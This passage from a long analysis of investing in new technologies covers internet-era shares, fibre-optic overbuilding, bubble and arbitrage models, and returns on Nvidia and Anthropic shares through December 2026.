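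Gottbrath and colleagues treat progress as something that happens while the researcher waits. But manufacturers improve their products partly by making and selling them. The headsets of the 1990s were too expensive partly because of their displays, and small, sharp displays became cheap because companies made billions of smartphones. If every buyer waited for the next model, manufacturers might never make it. A firm that waits also learns less about its own project, since a failed prototype can show which part most needs to improve.

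Another worry, that a rival will win the customers first, matters less than people often assume while important parts are still missing. Kapoor told Knowledge at Wharton that the first firms into such markets were at a significant disadvantage because they could not yet offer customers anything of value. Once the parts are ready, a firm that enters late may find that a rival already has the market.

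The opportunity may also vanish. In the factory example, waiting is worth 36 only if the firm can still build next year. If there is more than a 50% chance that it can't, the firm should build now. It should also build now if it would earn more than 30 in the first year instead of 10.

Luckey said that someone could have built his headset for a few thousand dollars in late 2007, and for about $500 by mid-2008, but nobody was paying attention. A founder with the same idea in 2008 could have waited three years without falling behind, but after five years they would have been competing with Oculus.

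## Internet shares from 1995 to the 2020s

Unlike virtual reality, the internet gave investors an obvious sign that its time had come. On 9 August 1995 Netscape, the sixteen-month-old maker of the most popular web browser, sold shares to the public for $28 each, and they ended the day at $58.25. The company had yet to make a profit. The offering is a good recognition date because many people afterwards thought the internet would matter.

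The table tests whether only people who see a technology coming can profit from it. If so, anyone who bought after August 1995 was too late. It covers the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index and the firms Amazon, which began as an online bookshop, and Cisco, which makes the equipment that directs traffic around the internet. Share prices are adjusted for later splits.

| | Early price | Peak | Low | Passed its old peak |
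|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | about 1,000 (August 1995) | 5,049 (10 March 2000) | 1,114 (9 October 2002) | April 2015 |
| Amazon | $0.075 (offering price, May 1997) | $5.33 (December 1999) | $0.30 (September 2001) | October 2009 |
| Cisco | $1.95 (end of 1994) | $80.06 (27 March 2000) | $8.60 (October 2002) | December 2025 |

Amazon peaked three months before the index did, and by 10 March 2000 it had already lost more than a third of its value.

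The next table gives the annualised return, before dividends, to a buyer at each of those dates. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, represents the broad market over the same periods as the Nasdaq. Both index columns run to 2 December 2026, when the Nasdaq closed at 24,689 and the S&P 500 at 7,401, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). The Amazon and Cisco columns run to 10 December 2025, when Amazon's share price was about $230 and Cisco's was $80.25.

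| Bought at | Nasdaq | S&P 500 | Amazon | Cisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early price | 10.8% | 8.6% | 32% | 13% |
| Peak | 6.1% | 6.4% | 16% | 0% |
| Low | 13.7% | 9.8% | 32% | 10% |

Dividends would add nearly two percentage points a year to the S&P 500 figures and less than one to the Nasdaq's. With dividends included, an investor who bought the whole Nasdaq index on the day Netscape listed beat the S&P 500 by about one point a year for 31 years. That gain was modest, but it required only public information and no stock picking. An investor who bought the index in March 2000 trailed the S&P 500 by about one point a year.

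The Nasdaq index rose fivefold between August 1995 and its peak in March 2000. It did not regain that level until April 2015, and by December 2026 it had risen almost fivefold again. Consumer prices rose about 38% between the 2000 peak and April 2015, so someone who bought at the peak and sold at the same price in 2015 lost more than a quarter of their money's purchasing power, excluding dividends.

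Amazon went public after the recognition date, and its shares made both early and late buyers rich. Even the unluckiest buyer, who paid $5.33 a share in December 1999, earned 16% a year, despite losing 94% in under two years and waiting almost ten years to break even. Much of Amazon's later profit came from renting out computing power, a business it launched in 2006. Few people who bought shares in an online shop in 1999 are likely to have been paying for that.

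Nobody in 1999 knew which internet company would do as well as Amazon. Suppose an investor split their money equally among Amazon and nine others at the peak, and the other nine went to zero. Amazon's 43-fold gain would have made the whole portfolio worth 4.3 times the original investment by December 2025, a return of 5.8% a year. If the investor had instead bought at Amazon's 1997 offering price and the other nine had still gone to zero, the return would have been 22% a year, so picking the right company mattered much less to people who bought before the boom.

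Cisco is the exception, because its shareholders did best before the web was well known. Its shares rose about thirtyfold between its listing in February 1990 and the end of 1994, or roughly 100% a year. Over the next 31 years they rose another 41-fold.

### Cisco after the peak

People who bought Cisco shares in March 2000 were right about the internet and its need for Cisco's products. Sherwood News' *After a quarter century, Cisco surpasses dot-com bubble closing high* reports that revenue had grown by nearly 60% a year from 1995 to 2000, and that analysts expected growth of more than 35% a year for the next two years. Instead, sales fell in the 2002 and 2003 financial years, and the shares lost nearly 90% of their value.

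In late 1999 Cisco sold for 96.7 times the next year's expected earnings, according to Parameter (2025). If Cisco could reinvest its profits at 35% a year, the formula for how long a firm must keep its advantage implies that it had to do so for about eleven years to give the buyer 10% a year. Its profits would then have been 28 times as large.

By December 2025 Cisco's share price was back at its peak, but its ratio to expected earnings had fallen to 19. Expected earnings per share must therefore have grown at least fivefold over those 25 years. An investor who bought at the peak gained only the dividends, which Cisco began paying in 2011 and which added less than one percentage point a year to the return.

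Cisco had bought back many of its shares, so its share price had returned to its 2000 peak while the company was still worth about $250 billion less than it had been then. Orders from companies building AI data centres then pushed the shares up by nearly 50% in five months, to a record $119.36 on 14 May 2026, as Estrada (2026) reports in *‘Critical infrastructure for the AI era’*. At that price, an investor who bought at the 2000 peak had earned 1.5% a year.

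### The people who paid for the fibre

Cisco's shareholders at least still owned a profitable company. The investors who financed the long-distance cables mostly did not.

In the late 1990s, firms such as Global Crossing, Level 3 and WorldCom spent heavily laying fibre-optic cable under land and sea. Digging is most of the cost of laying cable on land, so builders put in many more strands than they needed. Equipment makers then found ways to send more colours of light down each strand, which multiplied the capacity of fibre already in the ground.

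People in the industry often said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. In 1998 Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko estimated that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, the first rate would multiply traffic by about 2,000 and the second by eight. Traffic did grow exponentially, as predicted, but by 2002 only a few per cent of the installed fibre was in use.

Global Crossing, which investors had valued at more than $40 billion, went bankrupt in January 2002, and its shareholders lost everything. A Singaporean company then paid $250 million for 61.5% of the reorganised business, which valued all of it at about 1% of its former value. WorldCom, which had been hiding billions of dollars of costs, went bankrupt that July. Level 3 survived, but an investor who bought its shares at the peak and held them until another phone company agreed to take it over in 2016 got back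 about 3% of their money.

The next owners bought the cables very cheaply. In 2004 the Indian company VSNL, part of the Tata group, agreed to pay $130 million for an undersea network that had cost the American conglomerate Tyco billions to build. Google bought unused fibre for its own traffic. Cheap capacity also helped Indian software and call-centre firms serve American customers, and made it practical to offer free video on YouTube from 2005 and films on Netflix from 2007. Amazon's cloud computing business depended on it too, so Amazon's shareholders gained from a network that other shareholders had paid for and lost. Railway investors in the 1840s had also financed a useful network that earned them little, but most of them kept their shares.

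### Why informed traders didn't correct the prices

Many professionals thought internet shares were too expensive. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) cites an estimate that prices at the peak were justified only if several hundred internet companies grew faster, on average, than some of the fastest-growing single firms in history, while their shareholders accepted a return of zero for decades. In an efficient market, traders who know that shares are overpriced sell them until the price is right.

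Textbooks define arbitrage as buying an asset where it is cheap and selling the same asset where it is expensive, with no risk and no money of your own. Shleifer and Vishny (1997) point out in *The Limits of Arbitrage* that real trades are seldom like this. In their simplest example, two identical contracts on German government bonds sell for DM240,000 in London and DM245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys the first and sells the second is certain to make money if they can hold both contracts to the end. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to DM250,000, the trader must immediately pay DM5,000 or close the trade at a loss.

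Most people who are skilled enough to make such trades also use other people's money. Their clients can't easily judge the strategy, so they judge the results, and a trade that has gone wrong looks much the same whether the manager was unlucky or incompetent. Shleifer and Vishny capture this in one equation:

F₂ = F₁ − a·D₁·(1 − p₂/p₁)

Here F₁ and F₂ are the money that the informed funds manage in periods 1 and 2, D₁ is what they invest in the asset, and p₁ and p₂ are its prices. The parameter a measures how readily clients withdraw money after losses. At a = 1 the money under management falls only by the loss on the trade, and at a = 2 clients also withdraw a dollar for every dollar lost.

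Suppose an asset will certainly be worth 100 in period 3. Pessimistic investors would value it at 70 in period 1 and, if their mood worsens, at 50 in period 2. The market price is their valuation plus the amount informed funds invest. The funds invest all of their 20 in period 1, so the price is 90. If the mood worsens and clients withdraw as much as the funds lose (a = 2), the price falls to 54. The funds lose 8 and clients withdraw another 8, leaving 4. Buying at 54 would earn a certain 85%, but the funds have only a fifth of their original money to invest. If clients had withdrawn nothing, the price would have fallen only to 64.

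In this example the asset is underpriced. Betting against an overpriced one is more dangerous, because a short seller borrows shares, sells them and has to buy them back later, so the loss grows as the price rises. From the end of September 1999 to February 2000, the most expensive fifth of Nasdaq shares almost doubled. A fund that had bet $100 million against them would have lost nearly all of it about a month before the shares started to fall.

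This explains why a fund might refuse to bet against internet shares, but not why a fund that thought they were overpriced would buy them.

### Riding the bubble

Investors may pay a high price for a share because they expect somebody else to pay even more. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reviews an old theory in which this happens although nobody is fooled. In the theory, part of the price reflects only the hope of resale, and that part must grow fast enough to make up for the chance that it vanishes. If investors want 10% a year and there is a 30% chance of a collapse each year, the resale part must grow 57% a year for as long as it lasts (1.10/0.70 = 1.57).

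The theory fails if everyone knows a date by which the collapse must have happened. Nobody would buy just before that date, so nobody would buy just before that, and the reasoning runs all the way back to today. Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier (2003) found a way round this in *Bubbles and Crashes*, a paper that shares its title with Goldfarb and Kirsch's book. Their informed traders all know that the bubble will burst, and together they have enough money to burst it. The model works as follows:

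1. A share price grows at a rate g, which is faster than the safe interest rate r. Up to some date t₀ the company's prospects justify this. After t₀ only the enthusiasm of other investors does, and β, the fraction of the price that is hot air, keeps growing.
2. Nobody observes t₀. Informed traders notice the overpricing one after another, over a period of length η. Each knows when they noticed, but not whether they were among the first or the last.
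3. The price collapses when a fraction κ of the informed traders have sold. One trader alone changes nothing.
4. Each trader holds on while the extra growth is worth more than the danger, and sells when h × β = g − r. Here h is the chance of a crash, per year, as that trader sees it.

If the justified growth has a chance λ of ending in any year, the bubble bursts when hot air makes up this fraction of the price:

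β* = (g − r)(1 − e^(−ληκ))/λ

Suppose that the price grows 50 percentage points a year faster than the safe rate, λ is 0.2, the news takes three years to reach everybody, and the bubble ends once half the traders sell. Then β*, the fraction of the price lost in the crash, is 65%. Half the traders know about the bubble after 18 months, but each waits about seven months before selling, so it lasts 25 months. Waiting is sensible because a trader who is about to sell and stays in for one more month earns about 4.2% extra, which matches the average loss from a 6.4% chance of losing 65%.

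If the news takes six years to spread instead of three, the formula gives more than 100%. In that case traders never end the bubble, and it continues until something else ends it. Bubbles grow larger when traders disagree about when the overpricing began, even though everybody who has noticed the overpricing agrees that it exists.

In this model, news can cause a crash even if it reveals nothing about the company, because it gives traders a common moment to sell. A predictable date, such as Friday the 13th, does not have this effect because each trader would rather sell the day before. If too few traders sell to burst the bubble, those who sold learn that it is younger than they feared and buy back in, which strengthens the bubble for a while.

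The model depends on the informed traders being rich enough to burst the bubble whenever they agree to. It also depends on a large group of other investors who keep believing in rapid growth and buy whatever the informed traders sell.

### What the hedge funds did

Hedge funds, lightly regulated funds for wealthy clients, are about as close to those informed traders as real investors get. Brunnermeier and Nagel examined the quarterly holdings that 53 hedge fund managers had to report between 1998 and 2000. They defined technology shares as the fifth of Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to sales. At the peak in March 2000, these companies made up 31% of the funds' share portfolios, compared with 21% of the market as a whole.

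Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's main fund, said his team had called the end of the internet bubble too early, in the spring of 1999. In the third quarter of that year, the 53 managers raised their technology holdings from 16% to 29% of their portfolios.

The hedge funds' reports omit bets against shares, which could have offset their technology holdings. Brunnermeier and Nagel therefore compared the funds' returns with those of technology shares, and found that the funds gained when technology shares rose. Even funds that specialised in short selling didn't target technology shares until after July 1999.

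The funds also seem to have timed their sales well. Their stake in a typical technology company was largest one quarter before its price peaked, and much smaller afterwards. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings each quarter beat similar shares by 4.5% over the next quarter, and their other holdings had no such advantage. With only twelve quarters of data, luck could explain some of this. But managers who simply believed the hype would be unlikely to do this well, and Pástor and Veronesi's explanation of the crash doesn't allow for some investors predicting prices better than others.

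Hedge funds were too small to have ended the bubble, though, since the 53 managers held only about 0.3% of all American shares. Larger institutions are better candidates. Griffin, Harris and colleagues (2011) report in their abstract that institutions bought more of the new technology shares than individuals did as prices rose more than fivefold up to March 2000. Many institutions then sold at once, while individuals bought faster. This resembles the crash in the model, including who was left holding the shares.

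Julian Robertson's Tiger Management, one of the largest hedge fund firms, sold nearly all its technology shares in 1999, and one of its funds seems to have been betting against them. Clients left as technology shares soared. In October Tiger raised the notice required for withdrawals from three months to six, but the fund still lost about 25% of its assets to withdrawals in the last quarter of the year. Robertson announced in March 2000 that he was closing it, just as technology shares began to fall.

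Tiger's investors lost money on a forecast that proved correct, and they did not profit when it did. As far as the flows show, Robertson had to sell because clients withdrew their money, not because he had borrowed. Shleifer and Vishny had described this kind of forced selling three years earlier. In 2026, forced selling would come from leverage as well as withdrawals.

Soros's firm raised its technology share from under 20% to about 60% in the same quarter that Robertson's firm, Tiger, stayed out, and it took in new money. It was still heavily invested when prices fell. Clients withdrew, and its manager, Druckenmiller, resigned in April 2000. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said. Soros's firm survived but Tiger's funds did not, so a manager who wanted to stay in business had good reason to prefer Druckenmiller's mistake of holding technology shares too long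 to Robertson's of avoiding them.

### Could anyone have predicted the crash?

Eugene Fama defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", and says that nobody has found a reliable way to identify one in advance. In *Bubbles for Fama* (2018), Greenwood, Shleifer and You tested this claim on 48 American industries from 1926 to 2014. They looked for every case in which an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. Because they chose cases by price, their list isn't limited to famous booms, and many cases were in old industries such as textiles and steel.

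Greenwood and colleagues found 40 industries whose share prices had risen sharply. In 21 of them, the shares fell by 40% or more at some point in the next two years, which the researchers count as a crash. Those 21 industries had lost 42% on average by the end of the two years, while the other 19 had gained 46%. The average return across all 40 was almost exactly zero, the same as the market over the same periods. Fama is therefore right that a big price rise, by itself, doesn't predict that an industry will do worse than other shares.

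The chance of a crash is another matter:

| Two-year rise, both in total and relative to the market | American cases | Followed by a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Any industry at any time | | 14% |
| At least 50% | 168 | 20% |
| At least 100% | 40 | 53% |
| At least 125% | 21 | 76% |
| At least 150% | 15 | 80% |

Greenwood and colleagues repeated the test on foreign shares from 1987 to 2012. They found 107 cases in 31 countries, and half of those cases crashed. The chance of a further boom didn't rise as much as the chance of a crash. After shares in an American industry doubled, they beat safe government bills by 40% or more over the next two years in only 18% of cases.

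These findings can both be true because the shares that crash often rise a good deal first. On average, the 21 American industries that crashed peaked six months after the rule flagged them, having gained another 30%. The technology industries around 2000 varied enormously:

| Industry | Flagged | Months to peak | Further gain by the peak | Return two years after the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | March 1999 | 17 | 113% | −32% |
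| Computer software | March 1999 | 11 | 59% | −36% |
| Electronic equipment | December 1999 | 3 | 31% | −56% |
| Measuring equipment | February 2000 | 0 | 0% | −65% |

An investor who bet against computer hardware shares in March 1999 would have lost more than their whole stake before the bet paid off. The rule had also flagged software shares in August 1978 and October 1992, but they did not crash either time, and gained 128% and 42% respectively over the next two years.

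Public information besides the price rise itself helped to predict crashes. Crashes were more likely, and later returns lower, when share prices had become more volatile, the rise had sped up, newer firms had risen more than older ones or many companies were issuing new shares. In March 1999, 48% of software companies had gone public or increased their share count by at least 5% in the past year. Sales growth, which investors in 1999 often cited, didn't help to separate American booms that crashed from those that lasted.

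This is a real challenge to Fama's claim, but the evidence is thin. There are only 40 cases, and the four in the table were all part of one boom. Greenwood and colleagues tested many possible warning signs, so some would look useful by chance, although at least five remain significant after a statistical correction for this. The comparison with the market also leaves out that shares in general tended to do badly after these booms. As a result, the 40 industries returned 10% less than government bills over two years, while a typical industry beats bills by 21%. That gap would matter a great deal to an investor choosing between technology shares and cash, but with so few cases it could easily be due to chance.

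The warning matters most to people who can't hold their shares through a fall. Going by past cases, software shares in March 1999 had a wide range of possible returns, with an average about the same as the market's, and a better-than-even chance of a 40% fall within two years. An owner with no debts and no clients could wait out such a fall, but one who had borrowed half the purchase price would lose 80% of their stake, and a margin call would usually come long before then.

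## Nvidia and Anthropic, 2012 to 2026

Nvidia sells the chips that most AI runs on, much as Cisco sold the equipment that the internet ran on. In 2012 Nvidia mainly made graphics chips for video games. That autumn a program from the University of Toronto, later known as AlexNet, won an annual image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Its makers had trained it on two Nvidia gaming cards, which they reported in a paper they presented in December. Anyone who read it could have bought Nvidia's shares, which had traded publicly since 1999.

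The recognition date came more than ten years later, on 24 May 2023, when Nvidia forecast sales of $11 billion for the next quarter. Analysts had expected about $7.2 billion, and the shares rose 24% the next day.

The table gives returns for buyers at six dates, each measured to 4 December 2026. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that Nvidia fell 7.81% that day. 每日经济新闻's *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026) ("Nvidia Shares Fall More Than 9%") gives a price of $136.81 when the stock was down 9.14%, so it closed at about $138.80. The prices are adjusted for the two splits listed in Trendlyne's *Split history for NVIDIA*, which turned one share from 2012 into 40.

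| Bought | Price | $1,000 became | Annualised return | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2012, after AlexNet | $0.31 | $453,000 | 55% | 12% |
| End of 2016 | $2.67 | $52,000 | 49% | 13% |
| 30 November 2022, ChatGPT's release | $16.92 | $8,200 | 69% | 16% |
| 25 May 2023, after the forecast | $38 | $3,650 | 44% | 17% |
| End of 2024 | $134 | $1,030 | 2% | 12% |
| 6 October 2026, the peak | $240 | $580 | (lost 42% in two months) | |

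Both return columns leave out dividends, which would add one or two percentage points a year to the S&P 500's return. Nvidia's shares happened to rise about 8% on the day ChatGPT came out, after a speech about interest rates. Someone who bought the day before earned about 72% a year.

An investor could have ignored AI for a decade after AlexNet, bought Nvidia only once ChatGPT was famous and the company had announced its windfall, and still made 44% a year. Buying eighteen months later has so far been too late to earn a similar return.

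Holding Nvidia's shares was harder than it looks from the table. They fell 56% within 2018 and 66% between late 2021 and the autumn of 2022, based on the yearly highs and lows in Macrotrends' *NVIDIA*. An investor who bought at the 2021 peak has still earned 33% a year.

### Profits did the work

Any gain in a share price splits into growth in profit per share and a change in the price-to-earnings ratio (P/E). Nvidia earned $2.70 a share in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up from $1.30 a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). At a yearly rate of $10.80, the shares now sell for about 13 times earnings. The next table compares this with earlier dates, using the last quarter Nvidia had reported by each one. The row for the October peak also uses $2.70 because the peak fell within the latest quarter.

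| Bought | P/E then | Profit per share multiplied by | P/E multiplied by | Price multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2012 | 9 | 327 | 1.4 | 453 |
| End of 2016 | 32 | 130 | 0.40 | 52 |
| 30 November 2022 | 157 | 100 | 0.08 | 8.2 |
| 25 May 2023 | 116 | 33 | 0.11 | 3.7 |
| End of 2024 | 43 | 3.5 | 0.30 | 1.03 |
| 6 October 2026 | 22 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Only the 2012 buyer gained from a rising P/E. The other buyers paid a higher multiple than today's and needed profits to grow faster than the multiple fell. A P/E based on a single quarter's profit is noisy, especially in November 2022, when a charge of about $700 million for chips that Nvidia couldn't sell had depressed its profit. Based on the previous four quarters, the P/E then was 72 rather than 157. Even 72 is high, but the shares turned out to be a bargain.

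Investors who bought Cisco stock in 1999 also paid a very high multiple, and they would have done just as well if the company's profits had grown a hundredfold in four years.

### Was the early price wrong?

Analysts' forecasts of Nvidia's revenue were much too low at first and then got better. In late 2022, analysts expected roughly $30 billion for the financial year to January 2024, but Nvidia took in $61 billion. They forecast $7.2 billion for the summer quarter of 2023, and revenue was $13.5 billion. At the start of 2025, they expected a little under $200 billion for the year ahead, and revenue was $216 billion.

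Analysts rarely publish forecasts more than a few years out, so the earlier share prices are better judged by the profits needed to justify them. The first column of figures below shows the yearly profit per share that would have earned a buyer 10% a year, assuming the shares sell for 20 times earnings in late 2026. The actual figure is $10.80.

| Bought | Profit per share needed | Highest chance of the actual outcome that fits the price |
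|---|---|---|
| End of 2012 | $0.06 | 0.8% |
| End of 2016 | $0.34 | 5% |
| 30 November 2022 | $1.24 | 18% |
| 25 May 2023 | $2.66 | 38% |
| End of 2024 | $8.07 | |
| 6 October 2026 | $12.20 | |

The last column is calculated differently. At 10% a year, money grows 3.8-fold between the end of 2012 and December 2026. Nvidia's shares grew 453-fold. If the only possible outcomes had been that gain or a fall to zero, the 2012 price would have been fair if the chance of the gain was 3.8/453, or 0.8%. Outcomes in between were also possible and added to the shares' value, so buyers in 2012 must in effect have given the actual outcome a chance below 0.8%.

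The 453-fold rise doesn't show whether 0.8% was too low, because a share with a one-in-200 chance of rising that much will do so one time in 200. There is a strong case that the rise was a surprise as seen from 2012. Nvidia sold almost nothing to people doing AI at the time. Its yearly profit fell from $563 million to $440 million in the year after AlexNet, and was only $614 million three years after it. Even an investor who understood the AlexNet paper perfectly would have found no supporting evidence in Nvidia's accounts for a long time.

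The case for efficient pricing is weaker for May 2023, when Nvidia had just announced that demand was surging. It then beat analysts' forecasts quarter after quarter, whereas in an efficient market surprises should be bad about as often as good. Investors probably expected more than the published forecasts, since companies like to forecast low and analysts like to follow them, but the gap would have to be large to explain a near-fourfold rise in the share price.

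By the end of 2024, forecasting profits correctly was not enough to earn a good return. Profit reached $10.80, more than the $8.07 needed to justify the price, but a buyer at that date earned 2% a year because the P/E fell to 13.

### What else looked as good

This analysis starts with Nvidia because Nvidia won. An investor interested in AI who read the AlexNet paper in December 2012 had other sensible choices. Google hired AlexNet's three creators in March 2013 by buying their company. IBM had Watson, the most famous AI of the time, which had beaten *Jeopardy!* champions in 2011. AMD was the other big maker of graphics chips. Intel made the processors in nearly all servers, and between 2015 and 2017 it spent over $30 billion on companies that made specialised chips and self-driving technology.

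The table gives annualised returns to the end of 2024, again without dividends, which were substantial at IBM and Intel.

| | Bought at end of 2012 | Bought at end of 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 66% | 63% |
| AMD | 39% | 34% |
| Google (Alphabet) | 22% | 22% |
| S&P 500 | 13% | 13% |
| IBM | 2% | 4% |
| Intel | 0% | −7% |

An equal investment in each of the five companies at the end of 2012 would have returned 47% a year. Without Nvidia it would have returned 26%, still twice the market's return. This is better than the equivalent bets on car makers or internet shops, and is the best evidence here that investors could profit from foreseeing AI even if they couldn't pick the winner.

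This evidence makes early investing look better than it was, though, because anyone drawing up the list today remembers which companies mattered. AMD came close to bankruptcy in the mid-2010s and recovered mostly by taking server customers from Intel, a shift that had little to do with AI. The companies most focused on AI chips were start-ups whose shares the public couldn't buy. Intel bought one of them, Nervana, in 2016 and dropped its chips a few years later. Another, the British firm Graphcore, was valued at $2.8 billion in 2020 and sold itself to SoftBank in 2024 for a fraction of that.

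### Thousands of shares instead of one

A broader test has to start from something other than success. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, which first circulated in June 2026, starts from how much AI people use. OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests on to more than 400 AI models. Between January 2024 and April 2026 it handled 380 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. By the paper's estimate, OpenRouter handles about 2% of world use. The researchers combined the weekly growth in tokens, spending and users into one index. Then, for about 3,400 American shares, they estimated

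share's return = a + β × (AI index) + b × (market's return) + error

over the previous 13 weeks. A share with a high β tends to rise in weeks when AI use grows unusually fast, after allowing for the rest of the market. Each week they sorted the shares into five groups by β, bought the top group, sold the bottom group short and held both for a week.

Over the 108 weeks from March 2024, the top group of stocks beat the bottom group by 0.604% a week, or about 37% a year compounded. That is before trading costs, which would be high because the portfolio changes every week. Allowing for the margin of error, the gap could be anywhere from roughly 0.2% to 1% a week. Giving every stock equal weight, regardless of company size, roughly halves the gap.

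The shares with the highest β aren't the ones most people would call AI shares. AppLovin, whose software helps app makers advertise, has the highest β in the S&P 500, and AMD has one of the most negative. The technology sector averages close to zero. Some of this must be noise, since 13 weekly returns are few for estimating three numbers. But a rally in well-known AI shares doesn't explain all of the gap, which barely shrinks after controlling for a basket of AI-themed funds (0.531%) and shrinks more after controlling for semiconductor shares (0.350%).

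The gap could compensate investors for a risk they can't diversify away, since shares with a high β lose value when AI progress falls short of expectations. It could also have arisen because AI kept advancing faster than investors expected.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers looked at 29 model releases by five leading developers. High-β shares beat low-β ones by 1.7 percentage points in the five days after a release, which suggests that the releases surprised investors. With those weeks removed, the gap is still 0.343% a week, which the researchers take as a sign that news about releases can't fully explain it.

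It can't, but investors also learn about AI in other weeks, from company results and spending plans. It is also hard to believe that a gap this large is a reward for AI risk alone. Even 0.343% a week is about 20% a year, roughly three times the margin by which the American stock market has beaten government debt over the past century. If AI shares insure their owners against displacement, as some theories hold, they should earn less than other shares, though two years of good news could easily hide that. Surprise probably explains a large part of the gap, and it gives a buyer today no reason to expect the same return again.

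### The autumn of 2026

The sample stops in March 2026, six months before AI shares fell. Nvidia peaked at about $240 on 6 October, the day the S&P 500 also set its record. The main events since then:

- On 5 November it lost 9.26%, or $448 billion, in one day. Puri (2026), in *Nvidia Has Lost Nearly $1.4 Trillion Since Its October Record*, puts the fall since the peak at 24%.
- On 12 November Jensen Huang, its founder and chief executive, resigned.
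- On 17 November Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% in a year. The shares fell 23% that week anyway.
- On 23 November the board gave Huang his job back and the shares jumped 33%.
- By 28 November they had lost 26% for the month, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026).
- On 1 December they closed at $154.57, and on 4 December at about $138.80. They fell another 3.5% after the market had closed.

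Anyone who sold on Friday 13 November missed the 33% jump. The share price that day was about $125, working back from Total Real Returns' figure, which puts the shares 32% below their peak after inflation. By Monday evening the price was about $167.

Nvidia lost a quarter of its value in a month despite revenue growth of 103% over the past year, partly because its forecast for the next quarter is much weaker. It expects revenue of $130 billion, up 12%, but that quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13. Revenue per week would rise only 4%, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion, after rising 20% in the quarter before. The company also expects its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the chips) to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72%, which implies that gross profit per week won't grow. Nvidia usually beats its forecasts, and this one assumes no sales of data-centre chips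 to China, but investors who had been paying for rapid growth still had a reason to pay less.

A firm that reinvests all its profits at a 20% return has to keep that advantage for about nine years to give buyers at 22 times earnings a return of 10% a year. At 13 times earnings, about three years is enough. These figures are only illustrative for Nvidia, which doesn't reinvest all its profits. It paid out $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter, mostly by buying back shares.

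Reporters have given several other causes. *The stock market is still $5 trillion below its AI-fueled peak* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) traces the sell-off to doubt about whether the billions that companies have spent on AI will pay off, and also to the uncertainty over Huang. At its lowest point the S&P 500 had lost about $8 trillion, so the sell-off was not only about one company.

On 4 December, Nvidia said that it would file its quarterly report late. MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026) reports that the company admitted "material weaknesses" in its controls and said that senior leaders had failed to disclose relationships as its rules required. Nvidia is also re-examining some shipments to Taiwan, and American regulators and prosecutors are making inquiries. One analyst told MarketWatch that the notice suggests the published profits were correct.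 The P/E of 13 is based on those profits, so it would be wrong if they were.

The other news was that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, no higher than two months before and nearly 20% short of its target. *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that AMD fell 8% that day, Intel 7%, and CoreWeave, which rents computing power to OpenAI, 12%. None of them had Nvidia's filing problem, and Nvidia's 7.8% fall was in line with theirs, which suggests that worries about AI demand caused more of its fall than the filing problem did. Interest rates didn't cause it, at least not that day, since the yield on ten-year government bonds fell from 5.08% to 5.02%.

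### Anthropic, which most people could not buy

Anthropic, the AI developer that makes the Claude models, rose 4% on the day Nvidia fell 8%. Deutscher suggests that investors may see a rival's trouble as good for Anthropic. Someone who was right about AI could have owned either company that day, but almost nobody had been able to invest in Anthropic until two weeks earlier.

| Stage | Anthropic's value | Who could buy | Growth in value by 4 December 2026 |
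|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | Venture capital firms and other invited investors | 35-fold |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | Invited investors, including large fund managers | 12-fold |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | Invited investors, including sovereign wealth funds | 5.7-fold |
| Share offering, November 2026 | about $1.5 trillion | Investors whose bank or broker gave them shares | 45% |
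| First day's close, 19 November | about $1.75 trillion | Anyone | 24% |

The private investors' actual gains are smaller than those in the last column, because Anthropic issued new shares and each old share is now a smaller fraction of the company. If this reduced a March 2025 investor's stake by 30%, their money grew about 25-fold in 21 months. Nvidia's shares took from late 2012 until 2020 to rise by a similar factor, but anyone could have bought them.

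Ordinary investors owned a little of Anthropic through Amazon and Google, which had each invested billions of dollars in it, but only as a small part of much larger businesses.

Anthropic was not the obvious pick either, even for investors who could choose. In the same month of 2025, Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $61.5 billion and OpenAI at $300 billion. OpenAI was better known and had far more revenue. Its investors have done well too, but according to Deutscher, it is now trying to raise money at $1.25 trillion, about four times its 2025 valuation, and has had to lower its target.

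The early sale that gave up the most profit was forced. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, bought about 8% of Anthropic for $500 million in 2022. FTX collapsed that November for reasons unrelated to AI, and in 2024 its administrators sold the stake for about $1.3 billion to help repay customers. Even if later share issues had halved the stake, it would now be worth more than $80 billion.

Anthropic's IPO was the largest ever. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 and that they closed 17% higher on the first day, or about $97. *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Thomas Terrats, *Fortune*, December 2026) notes that the shares fell below $83 within a week, a loss of more than 14% for an investor who bought at the first day's close. By 4 December they were trading at around $120, about 45% above the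 offering price.

Two weeks of trading gives little evidence of whether $83 was too low. The 980 million shares are only about a twentieth of the company. Founders, staff and early investors hold most of the rest, and in a typical offering such holders can't sell for several months. When they can, it will become clear what price buyers will pay for those shares.

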